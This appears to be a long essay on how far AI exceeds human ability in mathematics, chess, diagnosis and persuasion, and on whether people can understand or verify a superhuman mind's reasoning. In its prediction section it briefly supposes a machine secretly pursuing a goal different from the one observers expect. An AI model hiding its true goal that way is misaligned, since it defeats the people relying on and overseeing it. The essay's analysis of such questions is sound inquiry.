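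One can object that the top of the range is in the wrong place. Great mathematicians also invent theories and decide which questions are worth asking, and a list of solved problems doesn't measure that. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) sorted the AI results into two kinds: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and new uses of known techniques. But the first half of that description is out of date, since only 21% of OpenAI's October results are counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed open problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

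It is hard to dispute that machines have passed mathematicians at solving open problems. In December 2026 djbinder ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most the whole profession had resolved in any previous year was four.

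Five years is still not "moments", and it doesn't show that mathematicians differ less in ability than chess players do. Spending on AI and the computing power behind it grew enormously in those five years, so progress was much faster than in the chess era. There is also no unit, like the Elo point, for comparing the step from word problems to olympiad problems with the step from there to the Riemann hypothesis. But the record is evidence against Grace's expectation that a general method would cross the human range no faster than narrow ones. General models crossed it in mathematics faster than specialised programs had in any of the board games.

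### The gap above in chess

Chess is the best place to measure how machines progress after passing human performance, because engines kept improving and testers kept rating them. The best program gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to July 2020, when the top engine had a rating of 3558. Chess engines passed the best human without slowing down, so they did not hit the limit that Bengio thought machines might share with people.

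The reigning champion in December 2026 is Gukesh D, who is defending his title against Javokhir Sindarov, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 7* (2026). A round 2750 will do for his rating. Stockfish had 3639 in one computer championship, as *Leela Chess Zero traps Stockfish in the King’s Indian Defense, Simagin variation* reports, and 3862 in another, according to *Leela Chess Zero traps Stockfish with BLACK*. With a lead of 889 points, the Elo formula gives Gukesh

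1 / (1 + 10^(889/400)) ≈ 0.006

points per game, or one point in about 170 games. With a lead of 1,112 he would get one in about 600. An error of 50 points in his rating would change either figure by about a third, which matters less than the disagreement between the two championships or the shortage of games between engines and rated people.

Taken at face value, the ratings put Carlsen's record 2,082 points above a beginner at 800, and Stockfish 757 or 980 points above Carlsen's record. The engine is therefore about a third to a half as far above the best human as the best human is above a beginner. AI Impacts adds that Carlsen's record would probably have been lower without engines to learn from, so the gap over people who had never seen a computer play would be a little larger.

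These figures may understate the engine's superiority, because chess between very strong players usually ends in a draw. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, which gave it 64% of the points, equivalent to a lead of only 100 Elo. As play approaches perfection, opponents make fewer mistakes, so a better engine has fewer chances to win.

### Playing without a queen

Another way to measure the gap is to see how many pieces the machine can give up and still win. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) predicted that a grandmaster rated 2500 would "reliably crush" AlphaZero if it played without its queen. They reasoned from a rating of about 3500 Elo for AlphaZero and a value of about 200 points for a pawn. A queen is usually counted as nine pawns, or 1,800 points, so losing it leaves AlphaZero at 1700, and a player rated 800 points higher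 scores 99%.

Nobody has tried this with AlphaZero, but Leela Chess Zero, an open project, has trained versions of its engine to play at odds, meaning with some of its pieces missing. On 30 March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara played a match against Leela, which started without one of its knights (Sadler, 2024, *GM David Navara*). These versions improved quickly after that, and by the end of 2025 they had played more than a million games.

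The strictest test was in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. The human players had 90 minutes each and were offered prize money for a win or a draw. Leela moved at the speed of blitz (games of a few minutes), played up to a dozen opponents at once on a home computer, and started most games without a rook. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), it played 31 rook-odds games against players with an average rating of 2166, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. A player rated 2321 would be expected to get the same result with all the pieces. Everyone who beat Leela played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by the website Lichess, and some players lost with 92%. Leela kept positions complicated until its opponents made one serious mistake and then several small ones.

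It did far better in blitz. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50, again without a rook, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. When it played without its queen, only players close to international master level, the title below grandmaster, broke even with it.

The table compares these results with the rule of 200 points per pawn. Each figure is the rating at which a person should break even.

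| Missing piece | Rule of 200 points per pawn | Slow games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2900 | about 2600 | – |
| Rook | 2500 | about 2400 | about 2900 |
| Queen | 1700 | – | about 2400 |

The rule works well in slow games, where if anything it overestimates the machine, but it is badly wrong in blitz. A grandmaster rated 2500 would score about 64% against an opponent who plays like a 2400, which is far from crushing it. No tournament has tested queen odds in slow games, but at rook odds Leela's performance was about 600 points lower in slow games than in blitz. If the drop is the same at queen odds, people rated about 1800 would break even and the grandmaster would score 98%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were therefore probably right about slow games and wrong about fast ones.

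A challenge in early 2026 confirmed that players' thinking time strongly affects the results. Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the programs, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against masters. Kaufman then gave the players one extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, succeeded, by 20 points to 14. Kaufman is sure that every further minute would have weakened Leela's results.

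A single number for the gap between people and machines in chess is therefore misleading. A strong grandmaster with minutes to think needs more than an extra rook to match the machine, but with hours, an extra knight may be enough. Kaufman also expects Leela to keep improving faster at odds games, which it starts with fewer pieces, than engines can at ordinary chess, where there is little left to gain. A rating based on ordinary games would barely reflect that improvement.

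### Low and high ceilings

In some tasks, machines soon reach a point where they can improve no further. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that English draughts, like noughts and crosses, ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Limit poker reached the same point in 2015 with Cepheus, a University of Alberta program that no opponent can expect to beat in the long run.

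Machines can still have room to improve at a solved game, depending on what counts as success. The poker program Cepheus plays so as not to lose to any opponent. Another program might win more money from weak players by studying their habits, as good human players do, but a strong opponent who noticed could then exploit it. Machines have already reached the limit of not losing, but how much they can win depends on how badly their opponents play.

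Prediction is limited wherever small errors grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that every bounce of a pinball multiplies any error about its position by ten. A machine that measures the ball's position a million times more precisely than a person can would predict only six more bounces, making it only slightly better at pinball. Another millionfold increase in precision would add just six more.

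Medical diagnosis also has a ceiling, 100% accuracy, but people are far below it. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reports a study in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference works 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. A perfect diagnostician would be right 2.8 times as often as these physicians on the hard cases, and the system is already right 2.3 times as often. The gap between the system and the best specialist in each field is probably smaller, since the study compared it with generalists.

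The limit of persuasion is harder to locate. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result shows that people who persuade for a living were not near the limit of what talk can do. A limit must exist, because listeners have only so much money and some won't change their minds whatever anyone tells them, but the study gives no sign that AI has reached it.

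Mathematics probably has the highest ceiling of all these tasks, since there is always a harder problem. This also makes it difficult to measure how far a machine exceeds people. Epoch AI asks contributors to its collection of open problems how many mathematicians have seriously tried each one, and how long the best-suited person would need for an even chance of solving it. Such guesses could be used to express a machine's lead in years of expert work. They stop being useful for problems that no mathematician would solve in a lifetime, which are the ones that would reveal a very large gap.

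### Why a fast crossing need not lead to a large gap

How far machines eventually surpass people at a task depends on how much room the task leaves above the best human and how long the machines keep improving, so it cannot be inferred from how long they took to cross the human range. Draughts programs took over 30 years to cross it and then had almost no room to improve. Chess programs took even longer and then gained hundreds of points. ImageNet programs took only three years, but the test could measure very little further progress because the trained person already made only 5.1% errors and about 6% of the labels are wrong.

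Bostrom's prediction that machines will pass quickly from the village idiot to the genius is separate from his claim that a superintelligence would be further from Einstein than Einstein is from the village idiot. Mathematics supports the first much better than chess does. It offers little evidence yet for or against the second, because machines have been above the best mathematicians for only a few months. OpenAI's October results came from giving its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model made no reported progress on nine tenths of them. If those problems are only slightly harder than the others, a small improvement in the model would solve most of them. If each is much harder than the last, machines could stay just above the best mathematicians for a long time, even though they crossed the whole human range in five years.

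## Theoretical arguments about whether people can grasp a greater intelligence

Grasping a greater intelligence can mean predicting its choices, following its reasons once it gives them, or knowing how much greater it is. People can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. A club player who loses to a chess program may understand afterwards why the winning move worked, even though they could not have found it. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can't follow the program's play, but can still compare its rating with those of human players.

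### Unpredictable moves and predictable outcomes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, imagines playing chess against Kasparov. Yudkowsky plays about two games a year. If he could predict every move Kasparov would make, he could play at least as well as Kasparov by making the same moves. He doesn't play that well, so he can't predict every move, but he can be almost certain that Kasparov will win.

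The underlying point comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who discovered it when he tried to write about a superhumanly intelligent character. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to create, names the resulting state of mind after him. In this state, the more intelligent we think a program is, the less sure we are of its exact moves and the surer we are of the result. Vinge was more pessimistic, and wrote that after greater intelligences arrived, the world would "pass beyond our understanding". Arbital rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

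A weak player knows a little about Kasparov's next move. Kasparov won't leave his opponent a checkmate in one, and he is more likely to open with his king's pawn than with the pawn in front of his king's knight. But Yudkowsky's confidence about the result doesn't come from these guesses, as he shows with a second opponent. Suppose a computer picks each move at random, using the probabilities that Yudkowsky would give to Kasparov's possible moves. On every turn, his prediction for the computer is the same as for Kasparov, but he would beat the computer easily. If Kasparov makes a move that seemed unlikely, he has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed, whereas the computer has probably blundered.

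Yudkowsky is confident because he knows that Kasparov wants to win and is good at it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, another essay from 2008, he gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. A commenter objected that this is unremarkable, since anyone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees knows how warm the room will be without knowing when the heating will come on.

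As the thermostat example shows, an observer can predict an outcome without understanding how a mind works, as long as they know its goal and have reason to trust its ability. In chess, the rules set the goal. Outside games, an observer can be wrong about what a machine is trying to do, and then the machine's ability makes the prediction less accurate. If an observer expects a driver to go to the airport but the driver is secretly heading for the harbour, a good driver is less likely to end up at the airport than a bad one who gets lost.

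Judging how much stronger a mind is requires evidence beyond its individual choices. Yudkowsky imagines a game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. He would guess the same moves for both players, so he couldn't tell which was better by watching them play. He believes Kasparov is better because he wins more, and could learn the size of the lead only from results or from people who play well enough to judge. Before a new kind of machine has any results, a weak observer has very little evidence of its strength.

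Being surprised by a mind isn't evidence that it is superior. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a program less able than people overall can still surprise them by searching where they wouldn't think to look. A superior mind also isn't always surprising. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim that people can't predict a smarter agent's moves to domains too complicated for perfect play, so the claim doesn't cover noughts and crosses.

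Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a formal proof in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system. However, a commenter on *Vinge's Principle* asked why a person couldn't predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its calculations on paper. In principle a person could. But at one position a second, day and night, it would take more than two years to retrace one second of the chess program Stockfish's search against AlphaZero, which covered 70 million positions, and about 400 years to predict a move that took three minutes. The impossibility is therefore practical and depends on how much time the predictor has.

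### Are there ideas that people cannot have?

Whether people could follow a greater mind's reasons is harder to settle. The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known argument for a permanent limit, though he was writing about consciousness, not machines. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the theory of electrons.

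He also describes an imaginary mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Because it has never perceived an atom, it could never form the idea of one, and so could never understand physics. It might still notice that the world needed explaining, but it would stay puzzled forever, even though nothing about the world itself would be mysterious.

McGinn thinks people cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward reveals conscious experience but not its connection to the brain, and he argues that studying the brain from outside won't reveal the connection either. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's work for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor describes such a limit in two ways: we are not smart enough, or we are "smart in the wrong way". If McGinn is right, a machine that forms concepts differently might understand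 consciousness but be unable to explain it to people.

McGinn took part of this idea from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) defends the distinction with biology. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects genes to both enable and limit mental abilities in the same way. Rats can't learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, because they lack the concept. People may be able to solve what is a mystery to rats, and a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries simple.

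Chomsky makes it plausible that human understanding has limits, but his argument doesn't locate them. They might lie well beyond anything people would ever need to learn from a machine. His account of Isaac Newton also suggests that people can make good use of a theory they don't fully understand. Newton thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space. His theory still predicted the motions of the planets, and later physicists stopped asking for the kind of explanation he had wanted. People might likewise be able to use a machine's theory and test its predictions while finding it as baffling as Newton found gravity.

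### The argument from automata

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that some of an AI's decisions are incomprehensible, meaning that no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of them. One of his arguments uses the fact that some classes of automata, simple mathematical models of machines that read strings of symbols, can recognise patterns that weaker classes can't.

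For example, a machine with only ten internal states might have to check whether a string such as ((())) has as many closing brackets as opening ones. It may have read anywhere from 0 to 10 opening brackets, which is eleven possibilities, so at least two of them leave it in the same state. From then on it treats those two cases alike, so it must get one of them wrong. A machine with unlimited paper avoids this problem because it can write down the count.

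Yampolskiy argues that people and superintelligences would be like automata of different classes. But the difference between the two bracket machines comes from unlimited memory, which no real mind has. Yampolskiy accepts that people with infinite time would belong to the same class as a superintelligence. He writes that the gap only looks infinite in practice, like the gap between a machine that holds a trillion items in short-term memory and a person who holds seven. His argument therefore supports a very large difference in degree, but not a barrier like McGinn's, which no amount of time or memory would remove.

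Yampolskiy's definition also sets a very high standard. He imagines a program that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide whether to grant a mortgage. If it explains a refusal by naming the two most important facts, the explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 might have changed the decision. By that standard, people can't explain themselves to one another either. As Yampolskiy says, most people can't explain how they recognise a face. They get by with explanations that leave out nearly everything, so a machine's incomplete explanations might be useful too.

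Yampolskiy also argues that some explanations can't be shortened. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of any given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits without losing information, because there are too few shorter strings to represent the rest. However, most strings are random, while good decisions usually exploit some pattern in the world, and patterns make short descriptions possible. So although some long explanations can't be shortened, it doesn't follow that important decisions will need them.

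People sometimes fail to follow a reason only because they lack the facts. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand the idea of running cold river water over a surface, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a solution because they don't know the physics behind it. A patient teacher could fix this in a few years, whereas nobody could teach a rat to solve a maze that depends on prime numbers. A machine's plans might baffle people because they lack the knowledge or because they lack the capacity to learn it, and they might not be able to tell which.

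### Tools, language and universality

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a book review replying to McGinn, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) accepts that some things may forever defy human understanding, but thinks McGinn gave up on consciousness far too early. A brain without tools can't manage long division, let alone calculus. People understand these things by using pencils, blackboards and computers for part of the work, so any estimate of human limits has to include the tools. McGinn also hadn't examined the concepts that computers had made available.

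Dennett also rejects the comparison with monkeys. A monkey isn't baffled by electrons because it can't understand a question about them, let alone the answer, whereas people do understand the question about consciousness. He asks McGinn for a real creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn mentions children, who are often in that position but grow out of it.

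Dennett's challenge to name an idea that people can't have is fair in the case of consciousness, but it does little to show that people could grasp a superintelligent machine's thoughts. If people were to a superintelligence as monkeys are to people, most of its questions would never occur to them, so they wouldn't feel baffled by its thoughts. They also couldn't meet Dennett's challenge, because they would need to have an idea in order to name it.

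Dennett's last argument draws on Chomsky and Fodor, who both say that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. He asks why these shouldn't include the ones that state the answer to a problem supposedly beyond us. But understanding a sentence takes more than knowing its grammar. "The zeros all lie on one line" is a simple sentence, but it doesn't convey the Riemann hypothesis to anyone who hasn't spent years learning which function has these zeros and why they matter.

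David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, goes much further than Dennett. He claims that people can understand anything that can be explained at all. His argument, which he sets out in the book *The Beginning of Infinity* and in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain is a universal computer, which means that with enough time and memory it can run any program.
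2. Its hardware therefore limits people only in speed and memory, and they can extend both with paper, computers or, one day, additions to the brain.
3. Any other mind, whether alien or artificial, is also running some program.
4. No other mind can therefore understand anything that people are inherently unable to understand.

The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that humans may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch says that believing in a realm only superhumans can explain is like believing in Greek gods.

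If Deutsch is right, the village idiot, Einstein and a superintelligence could all understand the same things, and would differ only in speed, memory and what they had learned. Neither of Yudkowsky's drawings shows this. Patel challenged Deutsch with a survey in which more than a fifth of Americans couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that, except for those with brain damage, people who can't do such tasks lack ideas and habits that they could acquire in the right circumstances. Patel pointed out that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, and Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might treat such twins alike in some unnoticed way. This explanation is strained, but the twin evidence doesn't settle whether Deutsch is right, because his claim is about what people could eventually understand, not how easily they learn.

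Chomsky objects that "infinite" doesn't mean "limitless". English, for example, has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are Greek. This is a good reply to the argument that science will eventually explain everything because its progress is endless. It is less effective against the argument from universality, because a universal computer can run every program.

Deutsch's argument is weaker where it moves from running a program to understanding it. A commenter on the forum post describes trying to explain to his kindergarten self how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols correctly without knowing why he was doing it. Similarly, someone who ran a superintelligence's program on paper would arrive at its answers but might understand none of them. Universality guarantees that people could reproduce what a greater mind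 does, but guaranteeing that they understand it would require changing them. Deutsch accepts this. He thinks artificial parts could give people any mental ability they lacked. He also guesses that apes could have a fully human intellect if someone rewired their neurons in enough detail.

Deutsch could accept the example of the speeded-up dog, which Walsh borrowed from Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), even though it seems to count against him. Extra time doesn't help the dog, which gets a thousand years in Vinge's version. Deutsch thinks people have a universality that animals lack, but he denies that there is another such step above people. He told Patel that no experiment could prove his theory wrong, and nobody has shown that a further step exists.

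### Explanations that take longer than a lifetime

Deutsch's claim also depends on people having enough time, and he concedes that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe. Suppose a machine explains a discovery in 20 million steps, each of which a trained reader can follow in a minute. Reading the explanation for 2,000 hours a year would take about 167 years, so no one could finish it, even though they could understand each step.

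Twenty readers could share the work and finish in a little over eight years, but each would understand only a twentieth of the explanation and would have to trust the others for the rest. If someone found concepts that packed a thousand steps into one, a single person could read the explanation in about two months. Mathematicians regularly find concepts that shorten long arguments. But some long explanations can't be shortened this much, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

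Deutsch's other remedy is to speed up the reader's thinking. But if nobody has yet built a device that can do this, his claim about human understanding applies only to future people with altered brains. Even if he is right about them, a machine could give reasons that no one now alive can follow.

One commenter on the forum post concludes that limits of quantity amount to limits of quality. That goes too far, because someone may later find a shorter explanation, while more training will never get the rat through its maze. But the two limits have the same effect on a person who has to decide today whether to take a machine's advice.

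### Checking an answer without following the reasons

People can sometimes verify an answer without following the reasoning behind it, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes 23 divisions if one tries the primes in order, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

The difference becomes enormous for large numbers. RSA-250 is a 250-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), finding its two 125-digit prime factors took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one computer core. A computer can multiply those factors together in a fraction of a second. By hand, the method taught in school takes 125 × 125 = 15,625 single-digit multiplications. At three seconds each, a person could do these in about 13 hours and then add up the results.

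Better methods reduce the computation needed to find a number's factors, but they don't change how the factors are checked. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) report in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* that factoring a 240-digit number took much less computation than earlier records had suggested, thanks to changes in the algorithm and well-chosen settings. Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260, the current record, on 3 September 2026, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Someone who knows nothing about these methods can still confirm that the factors are right.

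Computers can check mathematical proofs in a similar way. The author of a proof writes every step in a formal language, and a fairly small program uses a fixed list of rules to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. Neither the program nor the person who runs it needs any insight into the proof. This is how mathematicians could be sure of the Riemann proof so quickly.

People still have to read the statement whose proof the computer has checked. Suppose someone asks for a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The machine can prove that statement in one line, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and the computer will correctly accept the proof. Reading the statement is usually much easier than reading the proof, though the reader may have to learn many definitions.

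Someone who has checked an answer without understanding how it was reached knows that it is right, but not whether the same method would work elsewhere. Because researchers understand the known methods of factoring, they can estimate how much computation larger numbers would require. *New RSA number factored*, for example, estimates that breaking a key the size of RSA-260 is about as hard as guessing a 74-bit key. If a machine factored RSA-260 by a method nobody understood, people could still confirm the factors by multiplying them, but they would not learn from this whether the machine could also factor the 617-digit numbers that protect much of the internet.

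Checking the factors also gives poor evidence of how much stronger the machine is. They might come from a brilliant discovery or, like those of RSA-250, from known methods run on tens of thousands of ordinary computers. An observer can't tell which without knowing how much computing the machine used or seeing what else it can do.

Many decisions can't be checked quickly. Yampolskiy suggests that a chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. The opponent replies 11 times before checkmate. With only two possible replies each time, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 lines of play, which a person could examine in 34 hours at a minute each. With 30 replies each time, there are nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ lines, and examining them at the same rate would take longer than the universe has existed. Whether a person can verify the sacrifice therefore depends on the position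 as well as the person.

The man with the sketch of an air conditioner could build it and feel whether the room gets cooler. That test works for devices whose effects are quick and easy to notice, but a plan to prevent a war is harder to test. If war breaks out, the plan may still have been the best available, and if it doesn't, there might have been peace anyway. Someone who can't follow the reasons for such a plan can judge it only by the AI's record, which will come mostly from tasks where answers were easier to check.

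## What experts understood of machines that outperform them

Move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, in March 2016, is the best-known example of a machine's idea that experts at first failed to understand. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players normally make this kind of move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent secure a wide strip of territory underneath. One English-language commentator called the move very strange, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 a few months earlier, said that no human would play such a move, and soon afterwards called it beautiful. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a human choosing the move at about one in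 10,000.

After AlphaGo won the game, players studied the move to work out why it was good. They came to value the stone's influence over the centre of the board. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues note in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

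Explanations that people find after a win can be rationalisations, since it is easy to praise a move once you know the winner played it. A better test is whether people then play better themselves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study of more than 5.8 million decisions that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each move with the one it would have chosen, simulating about 10,000 game patterns per decision. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. The players also departed more often from moves seen in earlier games, and these new moves were good more often than before.

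Professionals learned something from the machines, but the study can't show how much they understood. A program judged the moves, so a player who memorised a program's openings would score higher even without knowing why they work. A move new to human games may also have come from a program the player studied at home.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested understanding more directly, by asking whether AlphaZero's neural network encoded chess concepts that people lacked but could learn. They first had to find these concepts. Each layer of the network represents a chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, one for each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

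This worked well for some concepts that people already have. The researchers fitted the weights to labelled examples, then tested whether new positions containing a concept scored higher than positions without it. The positions containing the concept scored higher 99% of the time when it was the presence of a particular piece, and 92% of the time when it was a theme from a set of strategic exercises.

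Unknown concepts have no labelled examples, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead. Before it moves, the program explores many continuations and picks the one it rates best. The researchers compared this line, move by move, with lines the program had examined and rejected, then looked for weights that gave each position in the chosen line at least as high a score as its counterpart in a rejected one. Many sets of weights can do this, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave only a few weights that matter. The result might represent more active pieces, for example. Reversing the comparison finds what the chosen line avoids, such as losing a piece. To concentrate on advanced knowledge, they used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

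Many of the candidates were useless or already familiar, and some applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the teacher's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. It trained on some of these positions and then faced others it hadn't seen. The researchers compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
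- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's own games through the network. In one layer, the numbers from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways and those from human games in 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. A concept passed if the patterns in AlphaZero's games reproduced its weights more accurately than the patterns in human games did. This step removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

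Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. Four of the strongest players in the world tried to learn them: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Gukesh D, now the world champion. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose a move in every puzzle without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main lines of its calculation, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

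The study reports the scores anonymously. The puzzle counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and the total number of puzzles each player saw, which was 36 or 48.

| Grandmaster | Before instruction | After instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

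All four players improved after instruction, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But one player gained only a single puzzle, the later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group solved both sets without instruction. Players could also have improved by noticing that AlphaZero's moves tended to look unnatural, without learning any particular concept.

The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking a pawn to advance, and then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which in one line allowed White to give up the queen four moves later for lasting pressure. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained what it achieved.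 The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before instruction and two of four afterwards. Provoking a pawn this way is an old idea, so only what AlphaZero combined it with was new.

Players who found AlphaZero's move didn't always fully understand why it was good. One grandmaster found the right move before instruction but missed part of the plan behind it, and later got another puzzle on the same concept wrong. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that familiar strategies influenced these decisions. Chess players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, while AlphaZero learned without them and gives more weight to space and active pieces.

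Schut and colleagues show that AlphaZero, a superhuman program, had at least a few ideas that were unfamiliar to elite players, and that these players could partly learn them from a handful of examples. They conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but their design can't support this for all of its knowledge. They searched only for concepts that a simple weighted sum can represent, and before showing any to grandmasters, they removed those that another program couldn't learn. The 97.6% of candidates they removed isn't an estimate of how much is unteachable, because it included noise and concepts that the student program already knew, and people might have been able to learn some that the program couldn't.

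### Why a good move may be of no use

A player can look up the best move and still be unable to use it, because its value often depends on finding a series of further good moves. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates how often this happens. A chess engine reports its evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the best move is Δ centipawns better than the next best, the model gives a player the probability

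*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

of choosing the best move. Δ₀ represents how coarse the player's judgement is. Barthelemy sets it at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners.

Suppose the best move is 30 centipawns better than the alternative at each of eight successive turns, counting both sides' moves. An expert has a 95% chance of finding each move and a 68% chance of finding all eight. A beginner has a 57% chance of finding each move and only about a 1% chance of finding all eight. The engine's evaluation is the same for both players, but it depends on a line that the beginner has almost no chance of playing.

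Barthelemy measures the difficulty of finding an engine's whole line in bits, with each extra bit halving the probability of finding it, and treats more than four bits as hard for people to manage. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, beginners would face six to seven bits on average. Experts would often face fewer than four, but they too would struggle when the position was nearly level, and about 64% of the positions were within one pawn of level. Barthelemy concludes that engine lines often exceed what most players can carry out. The bit figures were calculated from assumed skill levels rather than by testing players, and the four-bit threshold is rough. Still, they are a reason not to generalise from four grandmasters to everyone who uses an engine.

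### The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Everyone could at least see the move in Go, but Levent Alpöge did not publish a readable version of the argument when he announced the proof on 20 November 2026. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

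Alpöge says that he chose the strategy and that Claude did much of the work that followed. The strategy came from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has each solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

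Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. Alpöge recognised a form of Stepanov's method, without the repetition, in an argument OpenAI had released. He and Claude then looked for a way to add the repetition using theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts to deal with the primes up to *X*, or about a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion.

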